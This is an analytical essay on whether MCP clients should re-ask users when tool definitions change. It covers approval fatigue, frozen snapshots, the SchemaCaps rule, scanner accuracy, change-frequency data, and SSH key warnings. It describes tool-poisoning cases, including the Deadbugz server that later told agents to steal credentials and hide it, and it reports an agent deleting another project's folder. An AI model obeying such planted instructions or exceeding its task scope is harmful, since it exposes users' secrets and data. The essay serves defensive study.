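Other differences make approval without reading more likely. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees often judged a request by whether it fitted the task they had given the agent, and two-thirds of the survey respondents said they were less likely to grant one that didn't. A new description of get_weather has no particular connection to the user's current task, so this test is of little use. Refusing a changed definition is also more disruptive than refusing a command. The agent can often find another way to do the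 task when a user refuses one command, but a user who refuses a changed definition loses the tool until someone resolves the matter. And if the change prompt looks like the many command prompts before it, users may treat it the same way.

Defenders of re-approval can also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. The same users evidently do read some of what they are shown, which suggests that they scrutinize rarer, more informative questions more closely.

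But users can reject a perfectly safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so a rejection doesn't mean they caught an attack. Reading a plan is also often useful, since more than a third need changing and a bad one wastes an afternoon, so Herley's argument would lead us to expect users to read them. Reading a changed tool definition is seldom useful in this way if nearly all changes are harmless, however rarely the prompt appears.

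Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that showing people fewer prompts is enough to make them more careful. A second group saw only ten prompts because a model had approved the other eight actions for them. They allowed 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18. A third group set their own rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts on average, and allowed 66.8% of the prompted actions that went beyond the task. Their rules determined which actions they were asked about, so their rate isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, neither group refused a larger share of these actions than the group that saw all 18 prompts.

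## The case for freezing definitions and moving the decision away from the user

Someone could accept the evidence about careless approvals and still want clients to detect changes and hold them back, since neither step depends on anyone's attention. On this view, the mistake is asking the user, who is usually busy with something else. The client should keep using the approved text while an administrator, the platform's reviewers, or a program that can decide the easy cases rules on the new text.

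Keeping the old definition in use also makes a hold less disruptive. Trail of Bits' wrapper removes a changed tool until the user approves it, which gives the user a reason to approve quickly. With a frozen snapshot, the tool usually keeps working under its old definition, so the user doesn't have to approve the change to finish a task.

### ChatGPT's frozen snapshots

According to OpenAI's help page *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, once an organisation's administrator has approved a connection to a custom MCP server, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and inputs. If the supplier later changes them, ChatGPT keeps using the snapshot until an administrator reviews and publishes an update.

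Suppose a company has approved a weather server, and the supplier then rewrites the description of get_weather and adds a second tool, get_forecast. Employees' chats keep using the old description, and get_forecast does not appear. On ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, an administrator who wants the update opens the server's settings and presses Refresh. ChatGPT then shows a diff of the old and new get_weather descriptions and lists get_forecast as switched off, and the administrator decides whether to switch it on.

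A shared snapshot also helps against a server that sends a malicious description only to selected users. If the whole workspace uses one stored copy, every employee gets the text that the administrator saw. To get the same assurance across organisations, clients would need something like the public logs that browsers use for website certificates.

Like a pin, the snapshot does not cover the tool's code. OpenAI also uses snapshots in its public app directory, and an OpenAI employee said in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* that tool calls there still go to the supplier's live server. The hold on unapproved changes has also failed at least once, when ChatGPT loaded new interface files before the reviewers had approved the update. A developer on the same thread noticed this, and the employee confirmed that it was a bug.

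### When the snapshot goes out of date

The server can change after the definition is frozen, so the two may no longer match. If the weather supplier renames the parameter `location` to `place`, the model still reads the old definition and sends `location`, and the server may reject the call. OpenAI warns that calls can fail in this way. A compatible change, such as a new optional parameter, may cause no trouble, but after an incompatible change, an administrator has to refresh the tools before people can keep using them.

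OpenAI states that ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when a server needs review and that its error messages include no prompt to update. An administrator may well first hear about a change from a colleague whose tool has stopped working. That is a bad time to read the diff carefully, because publishing the update is the quickest way to get the tool working again.

In the forum thread *MCP App updates / notification*, a developer, Shay-NoodleSeed, reported that existing users had to reconnect an app after each new version, but ChatGPT did not notify them. The app stopped working, many users assumed it was broken, and the developer had to handle the support requests. A reply in the thread called this a known limitation.

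OpenAI could fix much of this by notifying administrators. But each notice would then be a request for approval, and an administrator of many busy servers would receive a lot of them.

### Reviewers as a bottleneck

In the public directory, where developers publish apps for ChatGPT users in general, OpenAI decides which changes to accept. Until recently, even a small edit needed a new review. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reports changing one tool description after approval and finding that neither reconnecting nor reinstalling the plugin brought in the new text. The solution was to create a new draft version, have the server rescanned, and submit the draft for review.

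Those reviews could be slow. In the thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer had waited almost two months to fix a small bug in an app's interface. Another reported a first review of about two and a half months that ended in a mistaken rejection, which OpenAI reversed on appeal. An OpenAI employee apologised and explained that the company had deliberately slowed publication while it rebuilt its systems to handle more submissions. Satisfied developers rarely post in threads like this one, so the typical wait can't be inferred from these complaints. But they show that legitimate changes are delayed when a central reviewer falls behind, and a correction to an unsafe description would presumably have waited in the same queue.

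OpenAI has since taken people out of most of these decisions. According to its *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI now scans each published server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. It checks each tool separately. If the checks flag a change, the old definition stays in use, and the developer can see the held version next to the live one. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes. The developer can fix the problem and request another scan, or appeal to a human review team. Automatic updates pause during an appeal.

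Human reviewers now have to look only at updates whose developers dispute the scan result. But a malicious description that passes the scan can reach every user of the plugin before any person has read it. A dishonest developer might also use the findings to learn which wording the scan flags, and rephrase the description until it passes.

### Asking only when a change widens what a tool may do

If a client could recognise changes that give the agent no new power, fewer changes would need a decision from anyone. Ameur and colleagues propose a rule called SchemaCaps for this purpose. They start from a real update to Desktop Commander, a server through which an agent can run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its tool `execute_command` accepted only two arguments, the command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a third, `shell`, which accepts any text and selects the program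 that interprets the command.

If an update lets an agent choose which interpreter runs a command, and every call that worked before still works, the update passes a test for backward compatibility. But if a user allowed only certain commands on the assumption that a particular interpreter would run them, those limits no longer determine what will run.

Ameur and colleagues describe an argument like `shell` as carrying authority, meaning that its value can determine what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how something runs. A web address for delivering results carries authority, while a page number does not.

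The rule compares the values that such arguments can take before and after the change. Write S for the old input schema, S′ for the new one, and K for the arguments that carry authority. Let π_K[S] be the set of all combinations of values that those arguments can have in calls that S accepts. The client may adopt the new schema without asking if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

In words, every combination possible under the new schema was already possible under the old one. Backward compatibility requires the reverse, that the new schema accept every call the old one accepted.

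Desktop Commander's old schema did not let the agent set `shell`, so the only possible value was "the server decides", which the paper writes as ⊥. The new schema allows ⊥ or any string, which is a larger set of values, so the client asks for approval. If a supplier instead makes an optional argument required, some old calls will fail, but the agent can't do anything new, so the client accepts the change without asking.

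When a server publishes a changed definition, the client goes through these steps:

1. It asks if the server's identity has changed, if someone has newly marked an argument as harmless in the client's own list, or if the server now labels the tool as riskier, for instance by no longer calling it read-only.
2. If the input schema is unchanged, it accepts the new definition without asking.
3. If the old schema makes arguments depend on one another, for example by requiring either an identifier or a file path, it asks, because checking each argument separately could miss a new combination.
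4. Otherwise it checks the arguments one by one. It asks if the schema used to reject an argument and now accepts it, if an argument has become optional or has a new default, or if it can't establish that the new values all fall within the old range.
5. If no check has raised a question, it adopts the new schema and records the decision in a signed log.

While a changed definition awaits approval, the client hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, refuse it, or approve it with tighter limits on the arguments.

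The client treats every argument as carrying authority by default and never relies on the supplier to identify the ones that do, so a supplier gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name. This adds an extra question about harmless additions, such as a priority field on a report, unless someone has listed them as harmless. Ameur and colleagues also tried to guess an argument's role from its name. About a quarter of the arguments this method flagged did not carry authority, and it missed at least 40% of those that did.

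### What the benchmark shows and what the rule lets through

To test the rule, Ameur and colleagues generated 600 changes to schemas small enough for a program to list every possible value, so they could determine whether each change widened the agent's authority. In 330 cases it did. A client that asked only about incompatible changes would have missed 272 of the 330. Pinning would have missed none, but would also have asked about the other 270 changes. SchemaCaps, when it treated every argument as carrying authority, missed none and asked about 123 of the 270, or 46%.

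An earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 widening changes in this benchmark, so the researchers added checks to catch them. The corrected rule missed none of the 333 widening changes in a second batch, but that batch came from the same generator. The researchers had also discarded about a third of the changes generated for the first benchmark because they had too many possible values to list, so the result is weaker evidence about large, complicated schemas. The researchers also replayed six real updates, including Desktop Commander's new `shell` argument, and the rule held back all six.

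The most serious limit is that step 2 lets through any change that affects only the description. An attacker could publish a harmless version of Invariant Labs' adding tool and later edit its description to include the instruction to redirect emails. SchemaCaps would allow the change without asking for approval. Ameur and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks through descriptions from the scope of their rule.

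On real servers, the rule triggered about half as many approval requests as pinning the input schema, but its inventors still expect that many to "invite rubber-stamping". They have not tested the rule on users. It could be used to make decisions about schemas without asking the user, but a person or another system would still have to read the descriptions.

### Letting users set limits in advance

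Li and colleagues keep the user in charge, but their program, ConLeash, examines the agent's calls instead of the tool definitions. When an agent tries to search a file, the user can allow access to that file only or to the whole folder that contains it. Later calls within that limit go ahead without a prompt, and a call outside it triggers a new one. Users can also state absolute rules in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone else.

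In a study of ConLeash, 16 people each used it for some tasks and an ordinary prompt offering Allow, Deny and Always Allow for others. They granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash's lasting permissions always had a limit, and they allowed it to let 41.9% of calls through without asking. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

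Before the study, only three participants reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used Always Allow to make prompts go away. The design is attractive for such users because someone who clicks Always Allow to get rid of a prompt at least grants something narrower than the whole tool. But the results don't establish that people set the right limits, since they mainly concern which options people chose and liked, in a small group recruited through university departments and LinkedIn.

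A limit on calls could also help after a definition has changed. If a user has allowed emails only to colleagues and a rewritten description leads the agent to send them elsewhere, the call should fall outside the limit. Li and colleagues did not test this, because they excluded malicious servers. ConLeash depends on a language model to work out what each call would do, and it would not stop an attack that stays within the limits.

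Their work does expose a weakness in letting an automated reviewer decide. They replayed 50 recorded work sessions containing 291 calls that exceeded what the user had permitted. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, and ConLeash caught 278. Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous in itself, so it let an agent working on one project delete another project's folder.

### How often automated reviewers are wrong

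The simplest automated reviewers look for fixed patterns in a description. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested a scanner that flagged instruction-like phrases, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught fewer than half of the attack scenarios. Some attacks got past it by presenting an order as company policy or using another language, and others by hiding their instructions outside the description. Most of its few false alarms came from legitimate advice to use a neighbouring tool instead.

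A scanner from the networking company Cisco, running on fixed patterns without a language model, did worse in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). It flagged tampered sessions slightly less often than untampered ones, so its warnings did not help identify tampering. In some of the tampered sessions, the change was in the server's code, where nobody reading the tool definitions could have seen it.

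Language models can read for meaning, and they catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025), a model that vetted descriptions raised the share of blocked attacks from 41.2% to 63.6%. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), one source of false alarms is that a model given only a description tends to call a tool unsafe because it is powerful, even when that power is the reason for having the tool.

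*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) reports the test closest to re-approval. It covers updates to skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The system checked the publisher and the software that each update relied on, then measured how much the meaning of the instructions had changed. It caught nearly all the malicious updates, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger, because an honest developer who reorganises a skill can change a lot of text, while a malicious instruction may need only a sentence.

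Classifiers trained on examples can do well in the laboratory but poorly on material from new sources. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that they were highly capable of recognising malicious descriptions. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on skills from sources that were absent from the training data. A simple word-based classifier flagged nearly all the malicious skills, but also most of the harmless ones. Two ready-made scanners raised very few false alarms but caught at most 2.5% of the malicious skills.

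| Automated reviewer | Source | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns in descriptions | *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* | 44.4% | 7.2% |
| Cisco's scanner, fixed patterns only | *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Language model reading descriptions | *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* | 63.6% | 18.8% or 28.2%, in different tables |
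| Comparison of a skill's old and new versions | Badhe and Tiwari | 92.5% | 37.0% |
| Word-based classifier, skills from new sources | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 95.6% | 62.4% |

The tests used different attacks, and the last two concern skills, so the methods can't be ranked by comparing rows. Still, none of these reviewers caught most attacks without also flagging a large share of harmless cases. Running several scanners together may not give a clear answer either. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 listings in a public registry of skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446.

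Reviewing an update's code can work better. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model rejected 98.3% of malicious updates and passed all 100 harmless ones when the code was readable, but did far worse when the code was obscured. A client connected to a remote server usually can't see the code.

False alarms matter most if a person has to deal with each one. Suppose one change in 1,000 is malicious. A reviewer with the error rates of Badhe and Tiwari's system would flag about 370 of the 1,000 changes, and at most one of those flags would be right. An administrator who read only the flagged changes would have fewer to check, but nearly all of them would be harmless.

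A frozen snapshot makes a reviewer's false alarms easier to tolerate. If the client holds back a harmless rewording by mistake, users keep the old wording and probably notice nothing, and the supplier has to resolve the problem. A platform can therefore accept many false alarms in exchange for fewer missed attacks. This doesn't work for incompatible changes, because the old definition stops working while the supplier waits for approval.

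### Whether administrators would read more carefully

Administrators may tire of approvals just as users do, and the code reviewers Yu and colleagues followed also became more likely to approve over time. Nobody seems to have measured how well administrators judge changed tool definitions.

There is reason to expect administrators to do somewhat better than users. An administrator can set aside time for the task, sees the old and new text together, and decides once for many people, so ten minutes of reading is easier to justify. This changes Herley's calculation. If a successful attack would take an hour from each of 500 employees, one administrator's careful reading could prevent the loss of 500 hours, which gives the administrator more reason to read than any single employee has. But a careless approval would also affect all 500 employees at once.

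Many users have no administrator. A developer who works alone and connects a coding agent to a server found online must either make the decision personally or rely on the software's makers, who often decline the responsibility. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* examined 12 ways of building agents and found that none compared a tool's description with the previously fetched version. The researchers sent five reports about this and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that protection against rug pulls belongs in the host program's review of tool calls. LangChain, which makes a widely used library for building agents, replied that the library was not the right place for validation. Microsoft replied that its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted.

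## How often tool definitions change, and how many changes are attacks

Records of real servers show that some users would see frequent prompts about changed tool definitions, as sceptics of re-approval assume, but many others would not. The sceptics also assume that nearly all these prompts would concern harmless changes. Attacks through changed definitions do look very rare, but nobody has enough data to say how rare.

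### Re-approvals in the SchemaCaps pilot

The most direct count comes from Ameur and colleagues' pilot of their SchemaCaps rule on real servers. They took the official MCP reference servers and the most downloaded third-party servers on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. For each package, they installed up to 20 releases from January 2025 to September 2026, started each release, and requested its tool list. This worked for 604 releases of 39 packages (26 official and 13 third-party), which gave 565 pairs of successive releases to compare.

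For each pair, they counted the tools present in both releases about which a client would have had to ask the user again.

| When the client asks | Official servers (337 pairs) | Third-party servers (228 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any change to the definition | 109 | 1,895 | 2,004 |
| At any change to the input schema | 87 | 1,110 | 1,197 |
| When the SchemaCaps rule can't rule out wider authority | 40 | 605 | 645 |
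| When calls that used to work might fail | 24 | 593 | 617 |

Of the 2,004 approval prompts under full pinning, 807 were only about changes to a description or title. A client could cut its approval prompts by 40% if it ignored these changes, but an attacker who wants to steer the model would put the instructions in the description or title.

Every rule also requires approval for new tools, and suppliers added 907 of them. If we include these, full pinning leads to 2,911 questions and SchemaCaps to 1,552, so SchemaCaps reduces the number of questions by 47%, compared with 68% when new tools are excluded.

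These totals don't describe any one user's experience. They are too high in one respect, because few people run 39 servers. But the pilot covered only about a third of the 1,856 releases published by the packages in its original list, so a user who installed every release could see more questions per server. The pilot also left out servers that clients reach over the web, whose suppliers can change a definition without publishing a release.

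### A few busy servers produce most of the changes

Under full pinning, users would be asked about 0.3 questions per pair of releases from the official servers and 8.3 from the popular third-party servers. At least two-thirds of the official servers' releases changed no existing tool, so someone who uses only those servers would rarely see a prompt.

Suppliers often make the same edit to many tools. One server for automating mobile devices added the same two arguments, both for file paths on the user's machine, to 37 tools. An error-tracking server added an argument for a regional web address to 15 tools. A client that asks about each tool separately would ask the user about the mobile server's edit 37 times.

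The pilot gives some idea of how much grouping changes by release would reduce the number of approval prompts. Ameur and colleagues guessed from arguments' names which ones carry authority, and found 84 changes that added or widened such an argument without breaking old calls. These changes came from six servers and fell in 20 pairs of releases, so a client that asked once per release would have asked about them 20 times instead of 84.

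Names can mislead, so three of the researchers also labelled arguments by hand. They concluded that at least 76 of the 580 schema changes that kept old calls working, or about one in eight, added or widened an argument that carries authority. These changes deserved a careful look, although the paper's examples are ordinary product features, not attacks.

The pilot's servers were not a random sample. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of 515 servers with 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and removed another 22.1%. A tool that changed ten times counts only once in these figures. But the servers averaged 18 versions each, and nearly half of the original tools apparently never changed, so a typical tool probably doesn't change in most releases.

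Liu and colleagues also sorted the changes into 18 patterns. In published packages, the two most common were a rewritten tool description and a new tool. On Smithery, a platform that hosts servers remotely, suppliers more often rewrote a parameter's description or added an optional parameter. The same six patterns were the most common in both places, and three of them involve rewriting a description. A client that asks for approval at every change would therefore often ask about a reworded description, usually one that an honest supplier had changed to make a tool clearer to the model.

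### What the public registry can and cannot show

Two larger studies used the official MCP registry, a public directory where suppliers list their servers. Its records contain a short description of each server, the packages to install and any web addresses, but no tool definitions. A supplier can rewrite every tool on a server without changing its registry entry, so these studies give a general measure of how often suppliers make changes but can't be used to count the prompts users would see.

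For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the whole registry of 21,643 servers in August 2026. Among the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses between versions. In 40.6% the change was silent, meaning the supplier kept the same identifiers but rewrote the description or pointed the identifiers somewhere new. For 370 servers, the web address moved to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, though from the outside they look the same as an attacker taking over a server.

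Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days, from the end of April to late July 2026, and found that 75.2% of entries never changed. This figure differs from Kraishan's because the two studies use different denominators. Most servers had published only one version and had had no chance to change, so the servers Kraishan counted as changed make up 21% of the whole registry, close to the 24.8% that changed in Bharti's study.

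Bharti found that the busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, which affects any estimate of how many users would see prompts. On a median day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If each day's changes came from a different set of servers, more than a third of entries would change within 30 days. Bharti found that 11.9% changed, because much of the daily activity came from the same servers changing again. Only 3.3% of the short descriptions changed in that time.

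New servers changed the most. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20 changes per 1,000 server-days to about seven. Kraishan found that half of the servers that ever changed did so within a day of first appearing. If tool definitions follow the same pattern, someone who installs a new server will get most of the re-approval prompts in the first weeks, when they know least about the supplier and what a normal update looks like.

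Prompts would therefore be spread very unevenly. Many users would see almost none, which weakens the argument that re-approval would wear people out. But those who see many would tend to be users with popular or fast-changing servers, which agents probably use heavily.

### Scans for poisoned definitions

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 registered servers for tool poisoning and found none. The scan checked for patterns typical of published attacks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide something from the user, or read a file of credentials first. With no cases in the sample, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.027%, or about one server in 3,700.

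The limit is probably looser. The scanner extracted tool definitions from the code of only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so it couldn't check definitions in the others. If we count only those 4,238, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. Kraishan also warns that the scanner would miss disguised instructions. And the code in a public repository may differ from what a remote server sends.

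Other scans found more, though it's unclear how much was malicious. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports 18 listings with suspicious tool descriptions across four server directories. Some came from a project made deliberately vulnerable to teach developers about security. Others told the model to use another tool, which honest suppliers also do. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), an automated audit of 414 servers on the open internet flagged 47 (11%) for tool poisoning, but these are not confirmed attacks.

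The estimates range from zero to 11%, which reflects differences between the scanners more than differences between the servers. Kraishan checked the scanner's findings of other kinds of weakness by hand and confirmed only 56% of them. None of these scans compared an approved definition with a later one, so even a confirmed case of poisoning would not have shown that the supplier had changed the text after approval.

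### Confirmed attacks through a changed definition

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a disclosure from the company Pillar Security, describes what appears to be the first known campaign based on changing tool definitions. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Most of them proposed adding a remote MCP server called productivity-suite to the project's configuration.

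The server offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarise it, and at first both worked normally. It counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, added instructions to its tool list for the agent to look for private login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who connected, read the definitions and tried one tool would have seen nothing wrong.

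Fogel recommends re-approval, which is well suited to this attack because the malicious text appears only after the user has approved the harmless version. A client could also treat the change itself as a violation, since MCP forbids servers from changing their tool lists as a side effect of other requests.

The campaign seems to have failed for a simpler reason: when Pillar Security reviewed its pull requests, no project had merged any of them through GitHub, and 19 were already closed. Fogel names no victims. PolicyLayer (2026), a security vendor's reference page, describes a search from before Deadbugz that had found no confirmed rug pull with named victims as of April 2026.

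Other attackers have used MCP servers without changing an approved definition:

- In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp began copying users' emails to an attacker. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions had worked as promised and that the next added a single line of code to send the copies. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also dates the change to version 1.0.16.
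- SANDWORM_MODE, malware that spread through npm packages in early 2026, installed its own MCP server on victims' machines. According to SC Media, the descriptions of its three tools told AI agents to steal credentials. This was real tool poisoning, but the descriptions were malicious from the start.
- In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) described servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They launched malware on Windows before the agent had called any tool.

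The postmark-mcp case is a rug pull in the ordinary sense, because users had come to trust the package before it became malicious. But neither account of it mentions a change to the tool's definition, and the added line could work without one. A client that pinned only definitions would probably not have flagged the change. A tool's behaviour can also change without malice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProbeID* that 7 of 59 real tools began to give different responses within eleven weeks, although their version numbers stayed the same.

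Known cases surely understate the true number, because a poisoned definition can include instructions to hide the attack from the user, and a victim whose client stores no earlier definitions can't check what changed. But the public record contains one campaign that rewrote approved definitions, with no known victims, while attackers who changed code or shipped malware from the start have done demonstrable harm. For now, attackers seem to have little need to rewrite an approved definition.

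### A worked example with ten servers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a user runs ten servers, five that change like the official servers in the pilot and five like the popular third-party ones. Each server publishes a release every two weeks, close to the pilot's average, and the user always runs the newest version. The example excludes new tools.

The user then receives five releases a week, 2.5 from each group. If the client pins whole definitions and asks about each tool separately, the number of questions per week is

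2.5 × 0.32 + 2.5 × 8.3 ≈ 22

Nearly all of them come from the third-party servers. A user with ten official servers would get fewer than two questions a week, and a user with ten popular third-party servers would get about 42. Under the SchemaCaps rule, the mixed set would produce about seven a week.

These numbers may be too high. The pilot sampled at most 20 releases from each package, so some differences between two sampled releases could have built up over several skipped releases.

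If the client groups all the changes in a release into one prompt, the third-party servers can cause at most 2.5 prompts a week. The official servers can cause at most 0.8, because a release that changes no tool needs no prompt. The total falls from 22 prompts a week to at most 3.3, and each prompt covers an average of at least 6.5 changed tools.

The number of these prompts that would concern an attack depends on the base rate, the share of changes that are malicious, which nobody knows. Ameur and colleagues mention no attacks among the 2,004 changed definitions in their pilot, but they weren't screening the text for malice. Even if someone read all 2,004 and found them harmless, a rate as high as one in 670 would still be compatible with that result, and the sample covers only 39 packages. The table therefore uses three assumed rates and supposes that each attack changes one tool.

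| Assumed share of changes that are attacks | Attacks on this user | Prompts that contain an attack, asked per tool | Prompts that contain an attack, asked once per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About one a year | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | One in about 9 years | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | One in about 90 years | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 15,000 |

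The top row is hard to believe, because if heavy users of MCP met a poisoned update every year, researchers would probably have found more than one campaign by now, even allowing for attacks that nobody noticed. If one change in 10,000 were an attack, the user would answer more than 1,100 separate questions a year and meet an attack about once every nine years. If this user refused bad changes as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, they would have to answer more than 70,000 questions to stop one attack.

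Grouping makes each prompt about 6.5 times more likely to contain an attack, but only because each prompt contains about 6.5 times as many changes. One change in 10,000 is still malicious, and the user has the same amount of text to read. By the earlier estimate from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, careful reading saves time if more than about one prompt in 2,600 is an attack that takes 40 hours to clean up. If a grouped prompt takes 6.5 times as long to read, that threshold rises to about one in 400. Careful reading would then not save time at the grouped rate of one in 1,500, even though that rate is above the original threshold.

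Grouping similar changes can still save effort. If a client showed the 37 identical edits to the mobile-automation server as one, the user could read them about as quickly as a single change. The client would have to check that the edits were identical, because an attacker could add the same harmless argument to 36 tools and put an instruction in the description of the 37th.

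## What people do when an SSH key or a website certificate looks wrong

The worked example uses the refusal rate from Anthropic's experiment with shell commands, because nobody has measured one for changed tool definitions. Two older kinds of warning are a closer match: the one SSH shows when a server's key has changed, and the one a web browser shows when a website's certificate, which is used to verify the site's identity, fails a check. In both cases, an attack and routine maintenance can trigger the same warning.

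### How SSH treats new keys and changed keys

Every SSH server has a host key with a private half, which it keeps secret, and a public half, which it sends to each client that connects. A client that already knows the right public half can detect an impostor because the impostor lacks the private half.

When a user connects to a server for the first time, the client has nothing to compare the key with. It shows a fingerprint, a hash of the key in 43 seemingly random characters, and asks whether to continue. To answer properly, the user has to get the correct fingerprint another way, usually from the server's administrator, and compare the two. If the user types yes, the client stores the key permanently (Neef and Wisiol, 2022, *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*) and doesn't ask about it again.

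If the server later presents a different key, the client by default prints a large warning and refuses to connect, without offering the user a prompt to accept the new key. The warning includes the line "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!", a note that the key may simply have changed, and advice to contact the system administrator. To connect, the user has to delete the old record. The client then treats the next connection as a first contact and shows its usual yes-or-no prompt, which doesn't mention that the server used to have another key.

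Users can change this behaviour with a setting that NetBSD's *ssh_config(5)*, a copy of the client's manual, describes as follows:

| Setting | Server with no stored key | Server whose key has changed |
|---|---|---|
| `ask` (default) | Asks the user | Refuses to connect |
| `yes` | Refuses until the user adds the key by hand | Refuses to connect |
| `accept-new` | Stores the key without asking | Refuses to connect |
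| `no` | Stores the key without asking | Connects, with some restrictions |

SSH therefore detects the change and blocks the connection without anyone having to notice, much as Trail of Bits' wrapper does with a changed tool. But unlike a client with a frozen snapshot, SSH can't fall back on the old key, because the server may no longer have it.

### What two help desks remembered

The most quoted evidence on changed keys is Peter Gutmann's 2011 paper *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, whose abstract is the single word "No".

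Gutmann planned to test whether users notice when a fingerprint is only approximately right, and approached two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. To find out how often people checked fingerprints at all, Gutmann first asked the IT support staff how many users had called or emailed over the past several years to verify a server's key when it had changed. The staff couldn't recall or find a record of a single case, so Gutmann dropped the experiment, reasoning that the result couldn't be worse than zero.

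The finding comes from support staff's memories and records; nobody observed the users. The article doesn't report how many keys had changed, how many people saw the warning, or how many of them connected anyway. The help desk would not have known about a user who asked a colleague or had read an announcement about a new server. Even so, the warning advises users to contact the administrator, and apparently none of several thousand people did so in several years.

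Later writers have added little firm evidence. *Improving SSH's security with SSHFP DNS records* (2022), a post by Neef on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, still refers to "anecdotal evidence" that many users blindly answer yes when they first connect to a server. In one such anecdote, *Why Key Fingerprints are Important*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis admits to seldom verifying fingerprints. Spinellis mistyped a server's address, typed yes to the unfamiliar key, and reached a password prompt on the wrong machine.

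### Help pages that call the warning normal

Users who look up the changed-key warning often find instructions for making it go away. Bitnami's *Learn about the SSH warning 'REMOTE HOST IDENTIFICATION HAS CHANGED'*, which the hosting-software supplier last updated in May 2026, calls the warning "normal" when a different machine has taken over the same network address. This happens often on cloud services, which reuse addresses. Bitnami tells users to remove the old record. For PuTTY, an SSH program that shows a dialog box instead of refusing to connect, it tells them to click Yes if they know why the key has changed.

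Stanford's *What is a "man-in-the-middle" warning?*, a guide for users of the university's research servers, is more careful about the risk, explaining that the warning may be due to maintenance or an attacker intercepting the connection. It then provides a short script that deletes the stored keys of four servers at once, and tells users to reconnect and type yes. The fingerprint in its example is cut short with dots, so readers can't check the one they see against it.

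A user who follows these instructions would respond to a real attack the same way as to an upgrade. Rackspace, another hosting company, gives better instructions. It warns users not to rule out an attack and has them check the fingerprint through the server's web console, which doesn't depend on the suspect SSH connection.

Help pages show what users read, but not what they do. Still, suppliers of agent tools would be tempted to give the same advice. If every update to a popular server triggered a re-approval prompt, the supplier's support page would probably tell users to expect the prompt and approve it. Users who approved prompts out of habit would then be following the supplier's advice.

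### GitHub's new key in March 2023

In March 2023, one harmless key change reached a very large number of developers at once. GitHub, which hosts software projects, found that the private half of one of its SSH host keys had briefly appeared in a public repository. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the company had no reason to believe that anyone had abused the key, but replaced it as a precaution at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March. Developers whose clients used either of GitHub's two other types of key noticed nothing, while the rest got SSH's warning that someone could be doing something nasty.

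GitHub told users to delete the old record and offered several ways to install the new key, including copying it from the announcement or running a command that fetched it from GitHub's website. Both methods rely on the website's certificate rather than the SSH connection in doubt, so they independently confirm that the key is GitHub's. GitHub also published the new fingerprint for comparison. But users could also regain access by deleting the record, reconnecting and typing yes without checking the key, and GitHub's post contains no figures on how many did that.

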